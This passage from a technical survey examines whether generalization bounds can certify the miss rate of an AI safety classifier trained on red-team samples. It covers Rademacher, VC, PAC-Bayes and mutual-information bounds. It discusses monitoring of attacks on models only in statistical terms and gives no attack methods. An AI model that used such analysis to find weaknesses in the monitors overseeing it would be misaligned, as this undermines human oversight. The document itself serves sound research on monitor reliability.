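*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves the dependence on $n$ from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. It uses the offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a multiple of each function's mean square before taking the supremum, so a function with large values raises the supremum only if it matches the random signs more closely. The result bounds excess risk in the more usual sense, the regret discussed earlier, so it can't certify a low miss rate by itself.

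A faster rate also doesn't help while the entropy of the class exceeds the sample size $n$. The fast-rate bound depends on the ratio of the entropy to $n$, and the slower bound depends on the square root of that ratio. The 36 matrices in the example hold about 21 million weights. With the weight count standing in for the entropy and 100,000 exchanges as the sample, the ratio is 212 and its square root is 15 (illustrative), so the fast-rate bound is looser.

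The norm-based version of the theorem by Li and colleagues appears to contain an error. Trauger and Tewari's metric entropy for a deep transformer is $a/\varepsilon^2$, where $a$ is a constant, but Li and colleagues use the logarithm of this expression in place of the entropy itself. Correcting this gives a bound of the form $a/(n\varepsilon^2)+\varepsilon$. Its minimum over $\varepsilon$ decreases as $n^{-1/3}$, which is slower than the rate the theorem was meant to improve. The rank-based version does not have this problem.

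Bounds based on the VC dimension do not involve norms. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that the VC dimension of a transformer with $W$ real-valued weights is at most of order $LW\ln(TW)$, and they construct transformers that nearly reach this bound. Their proof counts the discrete choices in a network's computation on a sample, such as which token has the highest score. Once these are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. For the example above, $LW$ alone is 255 million, about 2,500 times the number of exchanges.

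The proof needs hard attention, in which a token attends only to the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax, which can imitate smooth S-shaped functions known to make VC dimensions much harder to bound. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) handle softmax directly in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. For a fixed architecture, they prove an upper bound of order $T^4$ and a lower bound of order $T$, where $T$ is the length of the input. The upper bound has a fourth power because softmax uses an exponential for each pair of tokens, about $T^2$ in all, and the theorem they use squares that number. At 512 tokens, $T^4$ is about 69 billion. The constants depend on the architecture, so neither bound gives a usable figure for a particular classifier.

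Longer inputs make the 0–1 loss even harder to cover. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) describes a class of transformers that has infinite VC dimension when inputs may have any finite length, even though all weights lie between −1 and 1. If the attention and readout weights are bounded, the scores have a finite cover at every accuracy, and its size does not depend on input length. The difference comes from thresholding the scores, as it did for the linear probe. For classifiers that read long conversations, a certificate of this type therefore needs a margin or a limit on numerical precision.

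### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually build a safety classifier from a pretrained model, so in principle the hypothesis class only has to contain the classifiers that further training could have produced from that model.

In the 2017 bound, this means using the pretrained weights as reference matrices. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of the twelve matrices by a (2,1)-norm distance equal to a tenth of its spectral norm. The complexity term in the earlier illustration then falls from 0.13 to 0.013 if all spectral norms are 1, but is still 54 if they are all 2. The distance from the pretrained weights affects only the sum in the formula for spectral complexity. The product contains the norms of the full matrices, including the pretrained weights, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

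Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change more severely. It freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, whose rank is at most $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r=8$, it trains about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Arunan J (2026) shows in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* that the metric entropy for one such matrix of dimension $d$ is of order $rd\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Dudley's integral then gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{rd\ln(n)/n}$. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) similarly studies a variant with randomly drawn components, bounding how sensitive the output is to the adapter's weights and then covering those weights.

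Even this small class is large for a red-team sample. In an illustrative calculation with 100,000 exchanges and constants set to 1, the bound for a single adapted matrix is 1.9, and developers commonly adapt many matrices. Arunan J also proves a faster rate of $rd/n$ for the excess risk, assuming that the expected loss curves upwards around the best solution. His example, with $d=4{,}096$, $r=8$ and 10,000 training examples, gives 3.2 before constants. The constant in his theorem is at least 32,768 when the other quantities in it equal 1, in which case the bound falls below 1 only with more than a billion examples.

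A frozen backbone with a small trained head gives a much tighter bound. The backbone turns each exchange into a fixed vector of activations, so the hypothesis class contains only the heads. If the head is linear, the bound doesn't depend on the backbone's depth or spectral norms and is the same as for the linear probe, whose complexity term was 0.063 with 100,000 exchanges and a margin of 0.1. The first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ has this form, but a fine-tuned second stage has it only if its developers train just the last layer.

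All of these savings require that the backbone was not trained on the red-team sample. The proofs treat the frozen weights as constants and the exchanges as fresh draws from $Q$. If the backbone was trained on those exchanges, it is a function of the sample, and the hypothesis class has to include every backbone that the training could have produced. For example, a backbone that has memorised the sample could produce one large activation whenever it receives a memorised attack. A head with a single weight could then catch every attack in the sample with a wide margin but miss almost all new ones, and the bound for one-weight heads would wrongly certify it.

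Developers can break this condition without noticing if they use red-team transcripts to train the guarded model to refuse, then fit a probe to that model's activations on the same transcripts. The probe's small number of weights then no longer justifies the small complexity term. Attacks that circulate publicly may also have entered the pretraining data. The same restriction applies to the reference matrices and to the frozen part of a LoRA model. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the backbone before collecting the red-team sample.

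## Whether any uniform bound can be tight for large networks

The covering bounds for transformers are vacuous by wide margins, though a better bound might still exist. Three arguments suggest that tightening the constants and refining the covers would not be enough to reach one.

### Networks that fit random labels

The Rademacher bound is vacuous for a class that can produce every pattern of errors on the sample. If large networks can fit almost any random labels, a bound over all networks of a given architecture is also vacuous, however well the trained network performs.

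In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% and 86%. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the images has the same value in both runs. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot certify the 14-point gap for the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of 1.28 million random labels.

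They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The network uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line, and we number the inputs by their order along it. The $j$-th of its $n$ hidden units is zero on every input before the $j$-th, so we can set the output weights one at a time, each correcting the output on the next input without changing the outputs on earlier ones. For example, 18,096 weights would be enough for a hypothetical set of 7,000 exchanges with 4,096 activations each.

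The natural reply is to restrict the class. Zhang and colleagues allow for this, and their AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, although their Inception networks still fitted them almost perfectly. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) reports that self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the given labels with the model's own predictions, doesn't fit random labels either, and suggests that its Rademacher complexity may be low. These failures to fit random labels are weak evidence for a certificate, because a training run can miss the best fit in the class. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes exact computation of Rademacher complexity as infeasible for state-of-the-art models.

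Limiting the norms of the weights gives a class that we can analyse, but smaller norms don't reliably come with smaller errors. When Zhang and colleagues used a linear method to classify handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. These norms are not strictly comparable, because preprocessing may also change the size of the inputs, which affects the bound too. The random-label argument rules out tight uniform bounds over whole architectures, but it leaves open whether a well-chosen smaller class would give one.

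### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how norm-based bounds change with the training set size $n$. They trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits until each network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10. As $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$.

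These quantities appear in the numerator of the spectral bound by Bartlett and colleagues and of a similar bound. Both bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, despite the $\sqrt n$ in their denominators. As an illustration, at these rates a developer who trained on 16 times as much red-team data would cut the classifier's test error by 70%, but the bound used to certify that error would be 6.6 times as large.

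Whether the bounds grow depends on how the network is trained. The training above updated the weights after every image. When updates were averaged over 32 images, the bounds shrank as $n^{-0.23}$, though the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. With a single wide hidden layer, the bounds stayed almost constant. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noisier updates push the weights further without harming accuracy. The experiments count against these particular norms, but another description of the trained networks might have worked better.

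### A bad sample for every trained network

To rule out every such description at once, Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class to which uniform convergence could apply. Choose a set $\mathcal T$ of typical samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $\mathcal F_{\mathcal T}$ contain only the classifiers that training returns on those samples. The tightest possible two-sided bound is the smallest value, over all choices of $\mathcal T$, of

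$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal T}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathcal T}}\big|R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big|.$$

The two suprema pair each classifier with every typical sample, including samples it was not trained on. The bound is therefore large if each trained classifier fails on some typical sample, even when the classifier's true error is tiny.

The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It also has a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ independent normal coordinates of variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which gives the weights $w_1=2nu$ and $w_2=\sum_iy_ix_{2,i}$, so $w_2$ stores the noise of the training inputs.

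The rest is arithmetic. Count a score as positive when it is on the correct side.

- On a new input the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$. The stored noise is unrelated to the new noise and contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 for $D=1{,}000n$. The true error is then about 0.004% (illustrative).
- On a training input the stored noise matches itself and contributes about 32, so the score is about 36.
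- If we reverse the noise of a training input and keep its signal and label, the score is about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets it wrong.

Reversing the noise throughout the training sample $S$ gives a sample $S'$ that the classifier trained on $S$ gets entirely wrong. Normal noise is symmetric, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. We can't discard the bad samples as untypical, because the bad sample for one classifier is an ordinary training sample for another. If $\delta\le1/4$, any set $\mathcal T$ we choose contains a pair $S,S'$ for which the classifier trained on $S$ has almost no true error but 100% error on $S'$, so the bound is close to 1.

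Restricting the class by norm and margin does not help in this example. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs about $\sqrt{32}$, so even with the ramp width set to the full training margin of 36, the norm bound's complexity term is $2\cdot6\sqrt{32}/36\approx1.9$ at every sample size (illustrative).

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They built the bad sample by moving every training point to the other sphere and changing its label, which again preserves the distribution. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000, but its error on random test points kept falling as the training set grew.

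Jailbreaks alone do not establish a failure of this kind. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the misclassified inputs must correspond to the training inputs and together look like an ordinary sample from the same distribution, so finding misclassified inputs near arbitrary test points is not enough.

### Replies to the construction

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the result on spheres to the choice of data and architecture. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only bias term is at the output. If this bias is zero, moving a point outwards from radius 1 to 1.1 multiplies its score by 1.1. The sign stays the same although the correct label has changed, so a network that classifies the original point correctly must misclassify the moved one. A large enough output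 bias or a large enough training set removes the effect. Bachmann and colleagues therefore doubt that the example is relevant to more realistic data, in which direction carries information. Their remedy weakens the evidence from neural networks but does not affect the theorem about the linear classifier.

A more basic objection is that a certificate needs only the side of the bound that limits how far the true error can exceed the observed error. The bad sample does not violate that side, because the classifier's observed error on it is high and its true error is low. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, show that the construction does not apply to one-sided bounds. If training usually produces accurate classifiers, take $\mathcal T$ to be the samples on which it does. Every classifier in $\mathcal F_{\mathcal T}$ then has a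 small true error, which cannot exceed its observed error by much. But choosing $\mathcal T$ this way requires knowing the true errors, which the certificate was supposed to bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation and answer that existing tools are in effect two-sided. This is easy to verify for Rademacher complexity. Reversing all the random signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so $2\,\mathfrak R_n$ bounds the expected largest value of both $\hat R_S(f)-R_Q(f)$ and $R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)$. In the linear example, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the class contains a classifier that misclassifies every point in a fresh sample, namely the one trained on that sample with its noise reversed. Hence $2\,\mathfrak R_n$ is at least about $1-\delta$, or 95 percentage points for an illustrative $\delta=0.05$. Dudley's integral and generic chaining bound the same complexity from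 above, so they can't give a smaller value.

Another way out is to prove uniform convergence for a different classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate $g$, which may be random, and split the expected gap of the trained classifier $f$ into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R_Q(f)-R_Q(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[R_Q(g)-\hat R_S(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat R_S(g)-\hat R_S(f)\big].$$

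Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. In their example, the inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the classifier errs only on strings that are not in the training set but whose opposites, with every bit flipped, are. With $n$ training strings, the true error is at most $n/2^{2d}$, yet the classifier fails on the sample of opposites. Their surrogate is an average over the classifiers that training would return if the first $k$ bits of each training string were redrawn. A redrawn string rarely matches the original in all $k$ bits, so the surrogate rarely errs on any particular opposite. In an illustrative case with 100-bit strings, 7,000 examples and $k=30$, their theorem bounds the expected gap at 0.009 points.

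This shows that uniform convergence can contribute to a tight bound even where it fails for the trained classifier itself. Negrea and colleagues knew the distribution of the strings, so they could calculate the effect of redrawing. Using this approach to certify a safety classifier is harder, because a developer would have to redraw parts of red-team attacks according to $Q$ and then work out how the retrained classifiers behave. A developer who can draw complete new attacks from $Q$ can test the original classifier on them directly.

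### Classifiers with no training error

The classifier that makes the two-sided bound fail gets every input in the bad sample wrong. We can exclude it by requiring uniform convergence only over classifiers with zero error on the observed sample. Zhou and colleagues tried this in linear regression with noisy labels and many irrelevant inputs. Two-sided bounds fail there too, because the largest gap over all weight vectors with norm no greater than that of the fitted one grows without limit. Requiring both zero training error and a small norm gives a bound that converges to the right value, although neither condition is enough alone.

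Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with normally distributed inputs and general covariances. Let $L(w)$ be the expected squared error of the weights $w$ and $\hat L(w)$ the average squared error on the sample. If $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector and $n$ is large enough, then with high probability

$$\sup_{\lVert w\rVert\le B,\;\hat L(w)=0}L(w)\le(1+\eta)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2}{n},$$

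where $\eta$ tends to zero as $n$ grows.

The result is useful because its leading factor is 1. In favourable cases, fitting label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ exactly requires a weight vector of squared length about $\sigma^2n/\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2$. Substituting this for $B^2$ gives $\sigma^2$, the smallest error any predictor could achieve. A bound with a leading factor of 2 would give $2\sigma^2$, no matter how large the sample.

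Even so, the error terms are large at red-team sample sizes. Koehler and colleagues prove only that a constant in the general theorem behind this result is at most 66. As an illustration, with that value and 95% confidence, the theorem applies only with at least 13,000 examples, and at 100,000 it multiplies the leading term by at least 1.36.

Koehler and colleagues' result is the best evidence that uniform convergence can work for models that fit their training data perfectly. It covers linear predictors with squared error and normally distributed inputs. They leave open whether it extends to other distributions and to deep networks.

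### Bounds computed from the data and the classifier

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, dropped the assumption that a bound uses uniform convergence. They allowed any formula that estimates the true error from the sample and the trained classifier, including formulas that use norms, margins or the flatness of the loss. They asked whether such an estimate can be accurate for every training algorithm and every distribution on which some member of the class makes no errors.

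The theorem rules out a tight uniform bound when the class has VC dimension $d$ and the sample has $n \le d/2$ examples. For large $d$, any formula for the bound is off by at least about $(d-n)/(4d)$ in roughly half of the cases for at least one of two kinds of algorithm. Because $n \le d/2$, that error is at least about 12.5 percentage points.

Suppose the class can label $d$ exchanges in every possible way, $Q$ picks among them uniformly, and coin flips decide the true labels. A fixed algorithm ignores the sample and always returns the same classifier, which happens to be right everywhere. A random algorithm returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample. It is wrong on about half of the exchanges outside the sample, so its true error is at least about 25% when $n\le d/2$. In both cases the formula receives a random labelling that fits the sample perfectly, with the same probabilities.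 A valid certificate must hold for the random algorithm, so it has to be at least about 25% for the fixed algorithm too, even though that algorithm's true error is zero.

The theorem's condition on the VC dimension $d$ excludes small probes. In an illustrative case with 7,000 exchanges, a linear probe with 4,096 weights and its threshold fixed at zero has VC dimension 4,096, which is too low for the theorem to apply. A two-layer network with 32,096 weights has a high enough VC dimension, because the construction of Zhang and colleagues shows that it can label any 14,000 exchanges in every possible way.

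Whether a request is harmful depends on its content rather than on coin flips, so a margin bound might be tight on this task even though it is loose for random labels. The theorem permits this. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound for overparameterised models should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They also accept that tightness in every case may not matter to others, since one can check whether a bound is tight for a particular network. But the usual check compares the bound with test data, which already measure the error.

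### Bounds that also use the training algorithm

A formula that also receives a full description of the algorithm can do better. For example, if the algorithm always returns the same classifier, the observed error is an accurate estimate by Hoeffding's inequality. The second main theorem of Gastpar and colleagues is therefore a trade-off, which leaves tight bounds possible for some algorithms. If an algorithm performs well on one family of tasks, and samples from that family are hard to distinguish from samples of other tasks that it can't learn, then no formula can reliably estimate its error across all of these tasks.

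The example uses functions that compute a fixed weighted sum of selected input coordinates modulo a prime $q$. Any two different functions disagree on a share $1-1/q$ of all inputs, so a wrong function is wrong almost everywhere when $q$ is large. The algorithm prefers a subfamily described by $n$ free coefficients. Given $n$ examples, usually exactly one member of the subfamily fits, whatever the labels are. The algorithm returns this function, which fits perfectly whether or not the true function belongs to the subfamily. For $q=11$, its error is either 0 or about 91%, and any estimate of that error is off by at least 45 points with a probability above 40%. By comparison, choosing between the two values by coin toss would be wrong half the time.

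Neural networks can represent such functions for $q=2$, and some specially designed architectures can learn a suitable subfamily by gradient descent. The theorem is therefore relevant to some networks, but harm classification has little in common with modular arithmetic. The trade-off also depends on requiring one formula to work for all the tasks, so a developer who could justify excluding the indistinguishable ones would avoid it.

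*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) finds that algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable in certain ways have no tight bounds, while algorithms with sufficiently stable losses do. It relates the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, roughly how uncertain the true error remains once the sample is known. Tightness here is averaged over a specified family of distributions, so the developer still has to say which tasks are possible. Bounds based on mutual information or PAC-Bayes methods also take the algorithm into account, and their value for a safety classifier depends on similar assumptions.

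### What follows for a safety classifier

All three arguments concern certificates computed from the red-team data that trained the classifier. For a fully fine-tuned language model, they rule out a useful bound over the whole architecture and any formula that is tight for every task. They do not prove that every bound for a particular model must be loose. Nagarajan and Kolter note, for example, that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The arguments also do not affect the bound for the linear probe on a frozen backbone, which had a complexity term of 0.063 with 100,000 exchanges, provided that the probe achieves the assumed margin.

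These results are not evidence against held-out evaluation. Gastpar and colleagues explicitly exempt validation sets, and their example shows why. The guessing algorithm has an error rate of at least 25%, so twenty new exchanges would expose it with a probability of more than 99% (illustrative). In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, 7,000 new inputs would produce 0.3 errors on average. If there were no errors, Hoeffding's inequality would certify a true error of at most 1.5% at 95% confidence. The Rademacher bound for the same classifier is at least about 95%.

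## Chaining bounds that depend on the training algorithm

A uniform bound also covers classifiers that training almost never returns. Suppose a developer's training procedure can return any of a million classifiers but returns the same one on 99% of red-team samples. The union bound still contains the logarithm of a million. Bounds that depend on the algorithm replace this logarithm with a measure of how strongly the returned classifier depends on the sample.

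### Mutual information

Let $W$ be the weights that training returns on the sample $S$. Training may use random numbers, so the same sample can lead to different weights. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(W;S)=\mathbb E\,\ln\frac{p(W\mid S)}{p(W)},$$

where $p(W\mid S)$ is the probability of the weights given the sample and $p(W)$ is its average over samples. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The information is zero if training ignores the sample, and at most $\ln N$ if training picks one of $N$ classifiers.

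Russo and Zou introduced the basic bound, which for errors of 0 or 1 reads

$$\mathbb E\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

To prove the bound, we compare the real pair $(W,S)$ with a pair in which we draw the weights from $p(W)$ independently of the sample. For the independent pair, the argument behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}}\le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then limits how much the dependence between $W$ and $S$ can raise the average, so for the real pair the mean of $\lambda$ times the gap is at most $I(W;S)+\lambda^2/(8n)$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=\sqrt{8n\,I(W;S)}$ gives the bound.

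In the opening example, suppose the procedure picks uniformly among the other classifiers in the remaining 1% of cases. The information is then at most 0.19 nats, so with 7,000 exchanges the expected gap is at most 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 points from the union bound. These figures are illustrative.

The bound fails when training is deterministic and the data and weights are continuous, because the sample then determines the weights to infinitely many digits and the information $I(W;S)$ is infinite. Text is discrete, which makes the information finite, but the bound can still be vacuous. If different samples always lead to different weights, the weights identify the sample, and $I(W;S)$ equals the sample's entire entropy. At $h$ nats per exchange the bound is $\sqrt{h/2}$, which reaches 1 at 2 nats (about three bits), less than the entropy of even a few-word exchange.

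### Information at each scale

The infinite information comes from digits that hardly affect the classifier. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) uses chaining to make those digits contribute less to the bound. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two weight vectors be the largest difference between their losses on any exchange, divided by $\sqrt n$. For each $k$, divide the class into cells that each fit inside a ball of radius $2^{-k}$, with every cell nested inside a cell of the previous level. Write $[W]_k$ for the level-$k$ cell that contains $W$, and pick a representative $w_k$ for each cell.

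As in Dudley's argument, we split the gap of $W$ into links between successive representatives, and the link from $w_{k-1}$ to $w_k$ has length at most $3\cdot2^{-k}$. Because the cells are nested, knowing $[W]_k$ is enough to identify both ends of the link. The basic bound, applied to the links at level $k$, therefore gives $3\sqrt2\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{I([W]_k;S)}$, and summing over levels gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{gap}\big]\le3\sqrt2\sum_k2^{-k}\sqrt{I([W]_k;S)}.$$

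With $d$ weights and a loss that varies smoothly with them, the number of cells at level $k$ grows like $2^{kd}$. The information therefore grows at most in proportion to $kd$, and the factor $2^{-k}$ makes the sum finite. Replacing each information term with the logarithm of the number of cells recovers a Dudley-type sum, so the refinement doesn't help when training is deterministic and its results spread evenly over the cells. It doesn't help with the 0–1 loss either, because two classifiers that disagree on even one possible exchange are at the maximum distance from each other. A ramp loss avoids this problem.

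The main example in Asadi et al. has a single data point, drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The candidates are all directions in the plane, and the gap of each direction is the component of the data point along it. With probability $\varepsilon$ the algorithm returns the direction of the data point itself, which has the largest gap. Otherwise it returns a random direction. The expected gap is exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 0.063 for $\varepsilon=1/20$.

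When $\varepsilon=1/20$, the output reveals the point's exact angle one time in twenty, so the plain information bound is infinite. Classical chaining does not depend on the algorithm and gives 19.04 for every $\varepsilon$. The chained information bound divides the circle into $2,4,8,\dots$ arcs. At $\varepsilon=1/20$, knowing which half-circle contains the output gives 0.001 nats about the data, and knowing which of 1,024 arcs contains it gives 0.15 nats out of a possible 6.9. Each further halving of the arcs adds about 0.035 nats, while the weight in the sum halves. The resulting bound is 1.10.

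That total is still nearly 18 times the true value, and not much below 1.25, the exact expected gap of an algorithm that always returns the worst direction. The advantage is clearer when the algorithm rarely uses the data. At $\varepsilon=1/400$, the chained bound falls to 0.061, while the true value is 0.003. Much of the looseness comes from the constants in chaining, since the classical formula gives 19.04 for a quantity whose true value is 1.25.

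Asadi and colleagues also derive a version of Dudley's bound for training that returns a member of a small subset $T_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and a member of the remainder $T_2$ otherwise. It replaces $\ln N$ at each scale with

$$\alpha\ln N(T_1)+(1-\alpha)\ln N(T_2)+H(\alpha),$$

where $H(\alpha)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $\alpha$. The exceptions can still dominate. The earlier class of probes with 188,416 weights of 16 bits has a log-size of about 2.1 million nats, so a 1% chance of leaving the small subset contributes 21,000 nats. With 7,000 exchanges, those alone make the single-scale information bound 122 points (illustrative).

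### PAC-Bayes bounds

Mutual information averages over samples that the developer never sees. PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") use only the actual sample and hold with high probability. Before seeing the sample, the developer fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over classifiers, called the prior. Training then returns another distribution $\rho$, the posterior, and the certified classifier draws a fresh member of $\rho$ for each exchange. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

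$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}\ln\frac{\rho(f)}{\pi(f)}$$

measures how far training moved. In the form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, attribute to McAllester and Maurer, every posterior satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}R_Q(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

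If the prior happens to be the average posterior over all samples, the expected divergence is exactly $I(W;S)$.

The linear probe gives an illustrative calculation under the earlier assumptions (activations and weights of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 exchanges). The prior is normal around zero with standard deviation 0.05 in every weight, and the posterior is the same distribution centred on the trained weights. The divergence is the squared length of the weights divided by $2\times0.05^2$, which is at most 200 nats for any number of weights. The square-root term is then 3.2 points at 95% confidence. If an exchange has a margin of at least 0.1, noise makes the probe miss it at most 2.3% of the time. The certificate is therefore the share of attacks below the margin plus 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 points from the Rademacher calculation. However, this certificate covers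 only the noisy probe. When the original probe misses an exchange, the noisy one misses it at least half the time, so a certificate for the original probe is twice as large, which is worse than the Rademacher bound.

Chaining also helps when the posterior is a single classifier with continuous weights and so has infinite divergence from any continuous prior. At each scale, it compares the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\rho$ assign to whole cells. The divergence at level $k$ is then the logarithm of one over the prior's weight on the classifier's cell, which is finite if the prior gives weight to every cell. Summing the square roots of these divergences over scales gives something close to Fernique's integral, with the prior as the measure, but evaluated near the classifier that training returned instead of the worst one in the class.

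Audibert and Bousquet first combined PAC-Bayes with generic chaining in 2004 and extended the work in 2007. Asadi and colleagues report that these bounds hold with high probability and account for the variance of the classifiers, but use an auxiliary sample. Clerico, Shidani and colleagues (2022), in *Chained Generalisation Bounds*, give a chained PAC-Bayes bound that is finite even for deterministic algorithms. Their main result is a general method for deriving bounds on the expected gap. A plain bound assumes that the loss depends regularly on the data. Its chained counterpart assumes that the loss's gradient with respect to the weights does, because the gradient controls how much the loss changes along a link. One example is a chained bound that uses the Wasserstein distance instead of mutual information. They found no general rule for when the chained version is tighter, though it tends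 to help when training returns similar classifiers on most samples.

### Noise instead of cells

Nested cells are awkward to work with. They require a bounded class, and the information in a cell is often hard to calculate. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace the cells with blurred copies of the weights. Each coarser copy $W_{k-1}$ depends on the sample only through the finer copy $W_k$, and their bound is

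$$\mathbb E\big[\text{gap}\big]\le\sum_k\sqrt{\mathbb E\,d^2(W_k,W_{k-1})}\,\sqrt{2\,I(S;W_k)}.$$

The length of a link is now a root mean square instead of a worst case, and the amount of noise at each step can be chosen freely. In the circle example, shrinking the noise by a factor of 3.75 at each step lowers the bound at $\varepsilon=1/20$ from 1.10 to 0.50.

The method also handles unbounded weights. If the algorithm estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ by averaging $n$ observations, the expected gap between test and training squared error is exactly $2\sigma^2/n$. Stochastic chaining bounds this gap by $13\sigma^2/n$, whereas an earlier information bound decreased only as $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$.

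Lifting, which Liu used to prove the majorising measure theorem, leads to a bound that needs no explicit chain. Let $i(\sigma)$ be the smallest possible mutual information between $W$ and a second variable with the same distribution that lies within a root-mean-square distance $\sigma$ of it. This is roughly the number of nats needed to describe the returned weights to accuracy $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{gap}\big]\le2K\int_0^{\sigma_{\mathrm m}}\sqrt{\min\{i(\sigma),\,I(W;S)\}}\;d\sigma,$$

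where $K$ is the constant in Dudley's bound and $\sigma_{\mathrm m}$ is the root-mean-square distance of $W$ from the best fixed classifier. The integral therefore depends on how widely the trained classifiers spread, whereas Dudley's depends on the diameter of the class. For Gaussian processes, the version with $i(\sigma)$ alone is tight up to a constant for every distribution of $W$, if we allow the worst dependence between $W$ and the process.

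The bound is less sensitive to the algorithm than the chained sum in one respect, because it uses the same value of $I(W;S)$ at every scale. In the circle example, $I(W;S)$ is infinite and the output is uniformly distributed for every $\varepsilon$, so the integral doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ unless we round the angle first.

### Estimating the information

The numerical examples for these chained bounds are toy problems such as the circle and the normal mean. Clerico and colleagues acknowledge that information-theoretic bounds are hard to evaluate because they involve expectations over the unknown data distribution. To evaluate such a bound for a safety classifier, the developer would have to know how the trained weights vary across fresh red-team samples.

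Retraining on many such samples wouldn't give a reliable estimate of $I([W]_k;S)$. For deterministic training, this information is the entropy of the cell that contains the weights. With thousands of weights, nearly every run lands in a different cell at the finer scales. An entropy estimate computed from the observed frequencies of 1,000 runs cannot exceed $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$ nats, even if the true value is in the thousands, and an underestimate makes the certificate invalid. Upper bounds on the information are available for particular algorithms, such as training with added noise. For ordinary training, the safe upper bound is the logarithm of the number of cells, which gives the classical chaining bound again.

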